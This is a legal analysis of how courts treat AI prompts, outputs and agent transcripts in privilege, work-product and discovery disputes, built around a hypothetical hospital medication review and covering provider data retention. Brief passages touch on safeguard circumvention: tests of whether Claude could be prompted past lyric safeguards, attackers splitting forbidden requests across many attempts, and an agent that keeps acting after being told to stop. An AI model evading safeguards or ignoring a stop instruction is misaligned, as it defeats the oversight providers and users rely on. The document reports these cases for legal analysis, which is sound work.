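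Heppner's lawyers relied on *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in the same New York court protected a civil litigant's communications without requiring proof that a lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff said he disagreed with that decision. Heppner's case was criminal, but the criminal discovery rule that shields a defendant's own documents did not apply because investigators had seized the documents under a search warrant. The wording of the civil rule would support a hospital in a civil suit, though Rakoff's view of *Shih* suggests that he might not have found it persuasive.

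The courts disagree less about waiver than some accounts suggest. In *Heppner*, Rakoff found a waiver of attorney-client privilege. He did not decide whether sharing material with an AI tool waives work-product protection, because he found that the documents had never been work product. Foley & Lardner is therefore wrong to read the case as holding that it does. National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) rightly suggests that separating the two kinds of waiver eases much of the conflict.

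The judges' descriptions of the technology are still in tension. If an AI program is merely a tool, as Patti wrote, it is unclear why typing into it discloses anything to anyone, and Rakoff's footnote about lost privilege looks harsh. But when a provider keeps the text and reserves the right to pass it on, a company has access to the contents. The terms of the account seem a better guide to confidentiality than whether Claude resembles a person.

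None of these decisions settles the law. All of them come from trial-level judges, and no appeals court appears to have reviewed Rakoff's ruling as of early December 2026. Dorfman issued his decision as a short minute entry rather than a final judgment, and The Texas Lawbook treats it as a signal, not settled law. Texas also has its own work-product rule. An organisation choosing what its agents should record can't assume the judge in its next lawsuit will follow the ruling it prefers.

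### Losing protection by relying on the material

A party usually cannot present the helpful part of an investigation and keep the rest secret. *Concord v. Anthropic* is the most detailed application of this principle to AI prompts. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and they planned to have an investigator and client witnesses testify that Claude still produced infringing lyrics after Anthropic had added safeguards. The witnesses would say that anyone could write the prompts they used.

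In December 2025 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen held that this testimony put the investigation in dispute. To cross-examine the witnesses, Anthropic needed to see whether they had used tricks to defeat the safeguards and how the successful prompts compared with the failed ones. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that she ordered the publishers to produce all prompts and outputs that investigators and client witnesses had used after the lawsuit began.

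Lawyers' prompts were only partly protected. According to eDiscovery Today, van Keulen refused Anthropic's request for prompts that attorneys had crafted. However, *Split decision* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes a passage of her order that requires disclosure of prompts that attorneys drafted and then gave to investigators or client witnesses. The two accounts are consistent if the order protected the prompts that the publishers' lawyers used themselves but not those they gave to others. The same problem could arise when a lawyer drafts an agent's instructions and someone else runs the agent.

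Van Keulen let the publishers withhold the prompts from their investigation before the lawsuit. They intended to use that investigation mainly to show that getting lyrics out of Claude was easy and that Anthropic had acted wilfully, and Anthropic could cross-examine them about those claims with statistics. She ordered the publishers to disclose how many outputs were positive results, disputed results, refusals or otherwise harmless, reasoning that if they cited their positive results, Anthropic was entitled to know the total. Her order is a useful precedent for agent logs because it let the opponent test a claim without reading the content behind it.

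In *T.B. v. Big Brothers Big Sisters of New York City* (2025), a lawyer disclosed part of a ChatGPT transcript that contained a supposed summary of an article. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, the New York state court found that this partial disclosure had waived work-product protection and ordered production of the full exchange that led to the summary.

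If the hospital tells a jury that its agent checked 40 charts and found three wrong doses, the patient's lawyer can use both rulings. Because the hospital would be offering the search result as evidence, the patient could fairly ask how the agent searched, what it skipped and whether it reversed a finding about a fourth case. A judge might accept counts alone if the only issue were the size of the search, but probably not if the agent had to interpret ambiguous notes. The hospital could avoid much of this by proving the doses from the charts instead of the agent's review.

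Denying fault does not have the same effect. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* describes a February 2026 decision in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which a federal judge distinguished denying wrongdoing from inviting discovery into legal advice. By the same reasoning, the hospital could deny negligence without opening its lawyer's files to discovery. It would be more likely to have to disclose them if it argued that it had acted reasonably because it followed its lawyer's advice.

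Expert witnesses have their own disclosure duty. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Minerva26, 2 December 2026) reported a federal district judge's ruling on an expert whose team had used AI prompts to select the documents she reviewed. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them. A pharmacologist who let an agent choose which of the 40 charts to read could be in the same position.

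### Records kept for ordinary business

Many agent logs will never be protected, because companies create them to run the business. In October 2025, OpenAI lost a claim of protection for a spreadsheet in which its employees had entered prompts and outputs. OpenAI had argued that in-house lawyers asked for the work to check copyright compliance.

Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* explains why the court rejected the claim. The spreadsheet had no label marking it as privileged or confidential and no comments from in-house lawyers. Two entries suggested contacting a lawyer, but that did not make this business document a request for legal advice. The same reasoning would apply to a list of test results from any other software. According to Mondaq, the court did not comment on whether entering a prompt into a language model destroys privilege.

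The court took the same approach to a Slack channel that OpenAI said it had set up at its general counsel's direction for legal advice on copyright. The court examined the messages one by one, protecting some and ordering OpenAI to disclose others. A company that sends every agent log to a folder called "Privileged" should expect a court to review those logs individually too, because a label can support a privilege claim but doesn't establish one.

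Patti's order in *Warner* includes an example of a stronger claim. Besides Warner's AI material, he protected two internal investigation reports from the company she was suing, one by its compliance counsel and one by a compliance investigator. He read them privately, considered sworn declarations about them, and concluded that the company had prepared them because it expected litigation rather than in the ordinary course of business. The company had also given Warner the names of everyone its lawyers interviewed, so she could have questioned those people about the facts herself.

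An automatic log has a weaker claim to protection than either report. If the hospital's software records every agent run in the same way, the hospital will have difficulty arguing that one transcript exists because of an expected lawsuit. A long-standing policy of recording only what auditors need would at least leave fewer sensitive passages to dispute.

### The medication review, part by part

The hospital's best argument would be that the nurse's report made a lawsuit likely from the start, so the whole review was preparation for one. A judge would probably doubt this, because the officer wanted to know whether patients had received the wrong dose, and a hospital has to find that out whether or not anyone sues. Separate state and federal protections for safety reviews may apply even if no lawyer is involved, but they have their own conditions. State privilege rules, which vary, may also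 govern the patient's lawsuit.

Neither privilege nor work product protects the raw charts, which the hospital created to treat people, and copying them into a transcript does not change that. Health-privacy rules may limit who sees the charts, and the other 39 patients have a strong reason to object to disclosure, but that is a different ground for withholding them. Whether the agent's selection of charts is protected is a slightly harder question. If a lawyer had picked the 40 charts to test a legal theory, the list could reveal that theory, but the officer picked patients who had received one drug.

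The instruction, tool calls and approvals will probably be open to discovery too, because they record an operational task and who controlled it. The rejected draft of the supplier email, which includes the patient's name, is probably discoverable as well, because nobody was seeking legal advice at that point. Embarrassing content doesn't make the draft privileged or protected as work product.

Protection is least certain for the reasoning trace. Courts have so far ruled on prompts, outputs and other documents that people made with AI, but not on whether a model's intermediate text can be work product. A court might first ask whose thinking the trace reveals. In *Tremblay*, the prompts revealed what lawyers had thought. If the trace in the medication review contains the model's guess that a nurse was careless, it would be difficult to withhold, because it reveals nobody's legal strategy and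 came from a safety review.

The answer could differ if the hospital's lawyer had instructed the agent to look for weaknesses in the hospital's defence. The trace would then contain the lawyer's theories, and the agent might have developed them further. Protecting those passages would be consistent with *Tremblay* and with Rakoff's concern for lawyers' thinking. But a judge would still have to accept that text the lawyer never wrote, and perhaps never read, can reveal the lawyer's mental impressions.

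The memo to the lawyer has the strongest claim to privilege. The officer acts for the hospital, which is the client, and the memo is privileged if the officer sends it in confidence to get legal advice. The agent's help with the drafting should not defeat the claim any more than a secretary's would. But the memo should ask for advice, not just repeat the incident report. If it combines a request for advice with the report, a court might separate the two.

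The memo is stored both in the lawyer's mailbox, which has limited access, and in the agent's transcript, which also contains every draft. The provider processed all of this text before the lawyer saw any of it. Under Rakoff's reasoning, using a consumer account with a policy like the one Heppner accepted could defeat confidentiality before the memo was finished. Even under a business contract, the hospital would have to explain why the security team and an outside monitoring vendor could read what it calls a confidential communication with counsel.

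Jacklin-Levin (2026), in *Watch out for AI’s potential impact on legal privilege*, recommends that a system for such work be closed legally and contractually as well as technically. The provider should be bound to keep inputs confidential and not train on them, and the organisation should strictly control internal access. She writes mainly about South Africa, but she also describes *Munir v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, an April 2026 UK tribunal decision. The tribunal held that a lawyer had waived privilege by uploading client letters to a public AI tool, and it distinguished public tools from closed ones.

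The supplier email has no protection once the agent sends it to an outsider, and the supplier could become an opponent if the hospital blames the drug's label. If the email had repeated part of the lawyer's analysis, the hospital might therefore have lost both privilege and work-product protection for that part. An agent that can read legal advice and write to outsiders can cause this loss with a single email.

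A hospital that wants a protected investigation would do better to have its lawyer open a second one, in a separate workspace, after the officer has dealt with the immediate danger to patients. The lawyer could write the questions and direct the agent's use, which would give the hospital its best argument under Kovel and a clear reason for claiming work product. The hospital would still have to disclose the charts and the facts. The second investigation would not add any protection to the first transcript, which the hospital would have to keep if it expected a lawsuit.

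### Whether to create an AI privilege

Some people think the law should protect conversations with AI directly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a professional, and many of them cannot afford one. If prosecutors can read these conversations, the people who most need help may stop asking for it, or may avoid questions that could be used against them in court.

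Lawyers' use of research databases supports applying the existing privilege sensibly rather than creating a new one. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) points out that a lawyer's search history on Westlaw or Lexis can reveal strategy and factual worries, yet courts did not treat the searches as a waiver merely because an outside company processed them. The analogy works well for a lawyer who consults an AI system under confidential terms, but less well for Heppner, who was not a lawyer and had accepted terms that allowed disclosure.

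Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that builds AI for courts, also argue from existing law. In "The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor", an April 2026 article in the Sedona Conference Journal, they contend that Rakoff got privilege wrong. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's "Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor" defends him against that criticism. Both positions have some merit. Unlike a word processor, a chatbot answers back, but the user may still only be organising thoughts for a lawyer.

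Rakoff took the main argument against a new privilege from Ira Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege* (2025). The law protects certain relationships because it wants people to trust someone who has duties in return. A lawyer can lose a licence for betraying a client, a penalty an AI model can't face. Every privilege also hides evidence that might show what happened, and one that covered chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people would hide a great deal of it.

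Federal courts can recognise new privileges. The Supreme Court did so for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), when every state already had some version of the protection. States have not accepted a privilege for conversations with AI to a comparable extent. These conversations resemble therapy in that people may speak less openly if a court can later read what they said. But the psychotherapist in *Jaffee* was a licensed person with professional obligations, so Robbins's point still applies.

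The objection is stronger for agents, because they act as well as talk. A broad privilege over all exchanges between a user and an AI system could hide the record of a payment, a deleted file or a wrong dose, and a company could keep routine work secret by giving it to an agent. A legislature could avoid this by protecting only the questions that people without lawyers ask an AI system about their own legal problems, and leaving the system's actions and the data it retrieved open to discovery. The hospital has a lawyer, so this narrower law would not protect any of its transcript.

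## Copies held by AI providers, and zero data retention

The provider has already received the hospital's memo to its lawyer, along with every chart the agent opened, however a court treats the memo. How long the provider keeps this text, and who there can read it, depends on the type of account, the features the agent uses and whether safety software flags anything. Some judges now look closely at a provider's terms on retention and access before they allow confidential material to be put into an AI tool.

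### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI and Anthropic have separate terms for consumer accounts, business chat accounts and the API, which lets a company's own software call a model. An agent like the hospital's would normally use the API. The table shows the terms as of late 2026. The consumer retention periods come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The business periods come mainly from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and OpenAI's guide to API data.

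| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Training on consumer chats | Possible, depending on the user's settings | If the user allows it; de-identified copies for up to five years |
| Business chats | Until a user or the organisation's policy deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until a user or the organisation's policy deletes them, then up to 30 days |
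| API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days by default, longer for some features | Up to 30 days by default, longer for some features |
| Training on business and API data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission |
| Flagged material | Longer for legal or security reasons, with no fixed period | Up to two years for the text, up to seven for the safety scores |

When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training, but the data stays in models already trained on it and in training runs already under way.

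Companies that use agents can't always rely on the 30-day figure for the API, because both providers also offer services that host the agent itself and keep the session until the customer deletes it. If the hospital used one of these services, the text of 40 charts would stay on the provider's servers until the hospital deleted it.

Anthropic also has a Compliance API, which companies can use to audit their staff's use of Claude. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts of agent sessions on employees' computers stay in that system for six years unless the company sets its own limit. These copies could long outlast the transcript files on the employees' computers.

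These terms change, sometimes in ways that affect who can read old conversations. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks revisions to companies' terms, reports that on 28 May OpenAI gave workspace administrators authority to view, export and delete employees' conversations, which previously only the employees could view.

### Who at the provider can read the text

Programs called classifiers usually read the text first, scoring prompts and outputs for signs of misuse. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can hold those scores along with the text. Anthropic may keep its scores for five years longer than the text itself. Once the text is deleted, a hospital that wanted to dispute a score would need its own copy of the session.

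OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside contractors open content from consumer accounts to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs this access and advises users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes tighter limits for business customers who use its most capable models. Under these limits, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a classifier flags something, and they cannot alter the log of their own access. This is the company's own account, which customers would find hard to check, though eligible customers can get audit logs and hold the encryption keys themselves.

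### Whether this access defeats confidentiality

Judge Rakoff counted the AI provider's consumer privacy policy against Bradley Heppner's privilege claim. But if an outside company's ability to read a message always defeated confidentiality, very little business email would be confidential.

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell considered this in *Morgan v. V2X*, an employment discrimination case in the federal court in Colorado. *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (Smith, 2026) quotes her asking whether everyone with a Gmail account has forfeited confidentiality. She answered no, drawing on cases about police searches under the Fourth Amendment. She acknowledged that Fourth Amendment law differs from work product law, so the comparison is helpful but doesn't settle the question for attorney-client privilege. She also thought chatbots were riskier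 than search engines, because their makers design them to invite candid disclosure and people often don't know what happens to what they disclose.

A contract that bars training and lets a few reviewers see only flagged text seems much closer to the terms of an ordinary email service than to the policy Heppner accepted. The hospital could reasonably argue that such a contract preserves confidentiality. Its argument would be weaker if an officer had run the review from a personal account.

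### The contract terms required in Morgan v. V2X

Morgan, who represented himself, wanted to use AI to prepare his case. V2X feared that he would put its trade secrets and personnel files into ChatGPT or Gemini. Morgan proposed allowing AI in a "closed-circuit environment", but ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains that this wording covered intruders but not what the platform itself routinely does with data.

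On 30 March 2026 Braswell changed the protective order to require specific contract terms. As eDiscovery Today's *Use of AI Does Not Eliminate* (2026) and ACEDS set out, nobody may put confidential information into an AI platform unless the contract

- forbids the provider to store or use inputs to train or improve its model,
- forbids the provider to disclose inputs to third parties, except where the service depends on it and the third party accepts obligations at least as protective as the order's,
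- gives the user the right to delete all the confidential information on request.

The user must also keep written documentation of these protections. Braswell ordered Morgan to identify his AI tool as well. She accepted that his preparation with AI was work product, as Kirkland's *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI, Protective Orders* (2026) reports, but he had not shown that naming the tool would reveal his thinking.

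These terms disadvantage people without lawyers. Braswell recognised that the terms exclude most consumer AI tools, according to Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery*, and those are the tools such people can afford.

Another court went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros*, banning consumer AI tools for all discovery material, confidential or not. Arnold & Porter (2026) therefore describes *Morgan* as a floor. An excerpt published by Nelson Mullins shows that the *Jeffries* defendants had argued that nobody could retrieve a privileged document sent by mistake from a tool that had trained on it. Anthropic's account of what remains after deletion supports this argument.

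Standard business terms from OpenAI and Anthropic probably satisfy the training requirement. The right to delete everything is harder to satisfy, because both companies may keep flagged material even if the customer wants it deleted. Braswell's wording, read literally, could exclude even an expensive business account. A judge might well accept a narrow exception for material kept because of abuse or legal duties, but a party would be wise to ask before uploading anything.

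### Airbnb v. Tillman

Alan Tillman ran into the deletion problem while defending himself against a trademark suit by Airbnb in Kansas. The form protective order of the District of Kansas contains an optional paragraph on AI, which the court added at the end of 2025. A party that submits confidential information to an AI tool must ensure that

- it can delete the information when the case ends,
- unauthorised people cannot reach the information or the tool's results,
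- it uses the tool in a secure environment.

Robinson reports that Airbnb and Tillman adopted a stricter version in March 2026. It required a party to certify each safeguard in writing before submitting such material.

Airbnb then handed over marketing data, campaign reports, settlement agreements, enforcement correspondence and an expert's report. Tillman kept the files in a folder on his hard drive and gave a workspace in OpenAI's Codex access to that folder. He ran the workspace through a ChatGPT account of at least the Business level. He did not certify anything before giving it access.

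In April, Airbnb had reminded him of the procedure to follow before "uploading" its documents, and he later based his defence on that word. At his deposition in July he said he had uploaded nothing, because the files were still on his own drive. He also said he had used ChatGPT to help draft nearly every document in the case, and acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report.

Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland rejected the distinction. At a conference in September she said she could not believe, "under any read of the English language", that giving Codex access to the documents was not submitting them. In October she temporarily stopped both sides from giving AI platforms access to each other's confidential information. On 2 December she ruled that Tillman had violated the protective order.

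Her reading matches how these agents work. Codex can run on a user's computer, but its model normally runs on OpenAI's servers, so the agent sends a copy of any local file it opens to those servers.

It is less certain whether giving an agent access to a folder would be a breach if the agent never opened anything in it. Wieland's remark in September suggests that it would, but Tillman's agent had read at least one document, so the case did not depend on that point. Tillman had asked Wieland to rewrite the clause so that "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" would count as submission. She declined, noting that what he had done would meet that definition anyway. The safer assumption under a similar order is that access alone is a breach.

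Tillman also told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder and saved outputs, but could not "independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". OpenAI's terms support this. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* states that the company does not train on a Business workspace's data by default, even when the customer uses Codex. But its *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* allows up to 30 days for deletion, with exceptions for security, safety and legal obligations. Tillman could not see whether an exception applied to his files.

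Most business customers could not certify this either. The rule in *Morgan* is somewhat easier to follow because it requires a contractual right that the user can document, while the clause in Tillman's case required him to certify that he could actually delete everything.

Wieland's remedies were fairly restrained. She permanently barred Tillman from using any AI-enabled program on material Airbnb had designated confidential, and ordered him to move that material where his AI tools could not access it, with deadlines from 9 to 31 December. He must also pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case and did not strike the filings he had drafted with it. Either side may still object to the district judge.

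The Kansas form order also requires parties to return or destroy copies of confidential documents when the case ends, and it defines copies to include extracts, summaries and descriptions that contain confidential information. A party would therefore normally have to return or destroy any agent transcript that quotes or summarises the other side's confidential documents, including the version in a monitoring system. If the supplier in the medication case produced its batch records under such an order, the hospital could not leave them in a shared folder that its patient-safety agent searches.

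### What lawyers' ethics rules require

Lawyers also have a professional duty of confidentiality, which applies even if there is no lawsuit. It covers all information relating to a client's representation, far more than attorney-client privilege protects. The American Bar Association's ethics committee applied this duty to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024.

Before entering such information into an AI tool, a lawyer must assess how likely other people, inside or outside the firm, are to see it. The committee expects lawyers to read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or to consult someone who understands them. If the tool learns from what users enter, one client's information might later appear in an answer to somebody else, so the lawyer needs the client's informed consent. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is useful, what information it will receive and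 how that could harm the client; a standard sentence in an engagement letter is not enough.

ABA opinions are advisory, and each state has its own rules. In February 2025, Texas's ethics committee issued Opinion 705, which also tells lawyers to take reasonable precautions with confidential information. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-6 considers AI tools that record and summarise client conversations. Like agents, these tools leave a stored record.

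Formal Opinion 512 is mostly about information that a lawyer decides to enter. With an agent, the lawyer may choose only the task and the folders, and the agent chooses which documents to open. A lawyer who takes the duty seriously would therefore have to assess the risk for everything the agent can reach, including other clients' files.

### How zero data retention works

Customers have to apply for zero data retention, and at Anthropic each new organisation needs separate approval, even under the same account.

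Suppose the hospital has a zero data retention arrangement for its API calls. Its software sends the message list to the provider. The provider's servers process the text, automated safety systems check it, and the model's reply goes back to the hospital. The provider then discards the prompt and the reply. The hospital must keep the message list for the agent to work, because its software has to send the whole list again for the next step.

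Some technical traces remain for a short time. For example, prompt caching keeps an encoded form of the text so that the model doesn't have to process it again at every step. OpenAI deletes the encoded text within 24 hours, and Anthropic holds it in memory for a limited period.

The exceptions are more important:

- **Flagged content.** Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years despite the arrangement. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them.
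- **Legal duties.** Either company may have to keep data because the law requires it.
- **Other companies.** The arrangement does not bind the operators of websites and remote tools that the agent uses.
- **Particular models.** Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, unless it expressly authorises otherwise. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after written notice. Depending on the terms it then applies, it either keeps the content encrypted and closed to human review unless the law requires it, or lets staff review what its classifiers flag.

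Some features don't work under zero data retention. Anthropic rejects calls made directly from a web browser and returns an error if a customer without the required retention setting calls Claude Fable 5. OpenAI ignores instructions to store a response, so software that relies on stored responses has to keep its own copies.

Many other features still work but fall outside the arrangement. At Anthropic these include file storage, batch processing, running code on the company's servers and most hosted agents. Anthropic keeps the data from each feature for that feature's own retention period, which is up to 30 days for code execution. If a developer added code execution to the hospital's agent to calculate doses, patient data could be stored without any error to warn the hospital. Tools that run on the hospital's own machines, such as a text editor or a command line, remain covered.

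### The case for provider copies and the case against

If the provider keeps no copy of the data, intruders cannot steal it from the provider, employees cannot misuse it and courts cannot order the provider to hand it over. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve user data during the company's litigation with The New York Times. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data. Zero retention would also have left Tillman with much less to certify, although the exception for flagged content would still have prevented an absolute promise.

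The provider's main objection to zero data retention is that it cannot investigate misuse if it can see only one request at a time. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will succeed. Each version may look unremarkable alone. Larger operations, such as espionage or extortion, may also become visible only across many requests. Anthropic therefore imposed its 30-day rule in June 2026, although it expected customers to dislike it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company's statement in its risk report that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success". A company has little reason to invent a policy that drives customers away, so the security rationale is more credible.

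OpenAI agrees that some dangers appear only over time. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. But OpenAI argues that it can detect such patterns without letting its staff read the content.

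OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, leaves the prompts and outputs in storage that the customer controls. Automated software examines related interactions together. If it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only the category and severity. The customer can investigate using its own records and may share them with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a suspension.

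If this works, it answers much of Anthropic's argument, but OpenAI's announcement contains no figures on how many attacks the system catches or how often it raises false alarms. A harder problem arises when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI can act on the alert, but unlike Anthropic's reviewers, it can't read the conversations to work out what the attacker learned or which other accounts were involved. OpenAI's approach looks preferable for a hospital, whose staff are unlikely to be planning espionage, but keeping the text for 30 days has an advantage for a provider trying to stop a sophisticated attack on other people.

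The provider's copy can also help the deployer. If a fault or an intruder destroys the hospital's own log, the provider may hold the only remaining record of what the model received and wrote. With zero retention, that record is normally gone too, and the hospital would have to answer prosecutors' questions about the agent's actions using whatever its other systems had kept.

### The deployer's own logs remain

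Zero data retention limits only what the AI provider stores, not other copies of the run. If the hospital sends monitoring data to another vendor, that vendor's retention terms apply to that data. Private Safety Processing depends on a copy in the customer's storage, so a hospital that uses it with zero retention must keep prompts and outputs for at least some time.

Employers, too, can often access chat accounts. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns employees that an administrator may be able to access, export, audit and retain their data.

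Anthropic's Compliance API does not capture agent sessions on employees' computers if zero retention applies to them. A company that relies on those transcripts, normally kept for six years, for its audits would need to set up its own log before turning zero retention on. That log may then be the only complete record of a session. An opponent who wants the transcript will ask the company for it, and the company cannot refuse on the ground that its provider kept nothing.

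## How agent logs are preserved and produced in litigation

An opponent in a US lawsuit can obtain an agent's log on the same terms as any other electronic record. Courts have applied the existing rules on electronic evidence to AI prompts and outputs, and Kilpatrick Townsend found no court that had created a special standard for them. A company may still be able to withhold all or part of a log that is irrelevant, privileged, or too burdensome or intrusive to produce.

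As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a party must produce the full transcript of an agent's run. The closest rulings concern chatbot conversations and the prompts that an expert's team used to sort documents.

### What a party must hand over

Suppose the patient sues the hospital in federal court and asks for all records of the medication review. (Many such suits go to state courts, whose rules are often similar.) Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the request must be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit.

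The medication review is plainly relevant because it concerns the dose itself. How much of the rest of the transcript the hospital must produce is less clear. Judges are often reluctant to let a party black out passages of a relevant document just because the party considers them irrelevant. If a judge treated the whole run as one document, the hospital might also have to produce the 37 charts with correct doses, unless privacy rules protected them. The hospital could produce only the relevant steps if the judge treated each step as a separate record.

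Rule 34 limits requests to material in a party's possession, custody or control. Control normally includes anything the party has a legal right to obtain, and some courts extend it to anything the party could get in practice. The hospital possesses the transcript on its own server. It probably also controls the copies held by its monitoring vendor and AI provider if its contracts let it export them, but probably not the provider's internal safety scores if it has no right to see them. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) notes that contract terms on data ownership and confidentiality can affect what a company is able to produce.

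The rule also requires the hospital to produce the log as it ordinarily keeps it or in a reasonably usable form, unless the request specifies a form or the parties agree on one. Page images that separated each tool call from its result would probably not qualify.

### The duty to preserve and the penalties for loss

The duty to preserve evidence can begin well before anyone files a complaint, because it depends on when a party reasonably anticipates litigation.

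A litigation hold on AI records has to cover the software's settings. K&L Gates warns that telling employees not to delete anything may achieve nothing if a vendor's system keeps overwriting old sessions. Kilpatrick Townsend recommends that the hold notice name the AI tools it covers, define prompts, outputs and metadata as material to keep, and list every place where copies may be stored. Lawyers must also check that people have followed the notice.

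Rule 37(e) governs what happens if electronic evidence is lost anyway. It applies only if the party had a duty to keep the evidence, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. The penalty then depends on the harm to the other side and on the party's intent:

| What the judge finds | What the judge may do |
|---|---|
| The loss prejudiced the other side | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss |
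| The party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence | Presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the party |

Carelessness, even gross carelessness, is not enough for the penalties in the second row. Without prejudice or intent, the rule authorises no sanction.

An agent's transcript is hard to replace. The hospital could produce the 40 charts again, but not the reasoning trace. K&L Gates suggests that courts may be more willing to find prejudice when AI records are lost, because those records can show decisions that don't appear in the final documents.

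### The order to keep every ChatGPT conversation

The most extensive dispute over AI logs arose in the copyright litigation that The New York Times and other news publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers say that OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users who would otherwise have to pay. Logs of real conversations could show how often ChatGPT does this.

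The publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from routinely purging conversations that users had deleted, but in January 2025 the court refused to require "wholesale preservation". On 12 May they tried again, with a letter accusing OpenAI of deleting data in response to events in the lawsuit. The next day, before OpenAI had replied, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) reports that the order covered data that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy statutes entitled them to have erased.

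Wang was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete their conversations, and that the remaining logs would then make infringement look rarer than it was.

In its objection of 3 June 2025, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence that users behaved this way. It denied deleting anything because of the lawsuit, and said it already held tens of billions of conversations that the publishers could sample. It also argued that complying fully with the order would take months of engineering work, and that users who had chosen to delete intimate or confidential conversations would lose the protection OpenAI had promised them.

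API customers could not ask OpenAI to delete individual logs, which expired after 30 days anyway, so they could not have hidden evidence in the way Wang feared. This was OpenAI's best argument, but she still kept API data within the order.

OpenAI had also proposed testing the theory by checking whether conversations marked for deletion differed from the rest. Wang endorsed the proposal on 27 May but left the order in force while the parties worked out the details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

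On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from certain accounts, identified in the agreement by their internet domains.

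A dispute between newspapers and OpenAI therefore stopped the deletion of uninvolved companies' text for more than four months. If the hospital had used OpenAI's API that summer without zero data retention, OpenAI would have kept its copy of the patients' charts beyond the 30 days in its terms, and the hospital could have done little about it.

### The order to produce 20 million conversations

In May 2024, the publishers first asked for logs related to their own content. OpenAI (2025) explained in a later brief that it could not easily search for them because it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details such as the date remain searchable. To find every mention of The New York Times, it would have had to decompress billions of conversations.

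The publishers and OpenAI therefore negotiated a sample of conversations. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion, OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before agreeing to proceed with 20 million. Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024.

The sample is at most 0.2% of the stored logs, based on OpenAI's statement to the court that it held tens of billions of consumer conversations. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude in its summary of Wang's reasoning. Accounts differ on the share because some give the total only as "billions".

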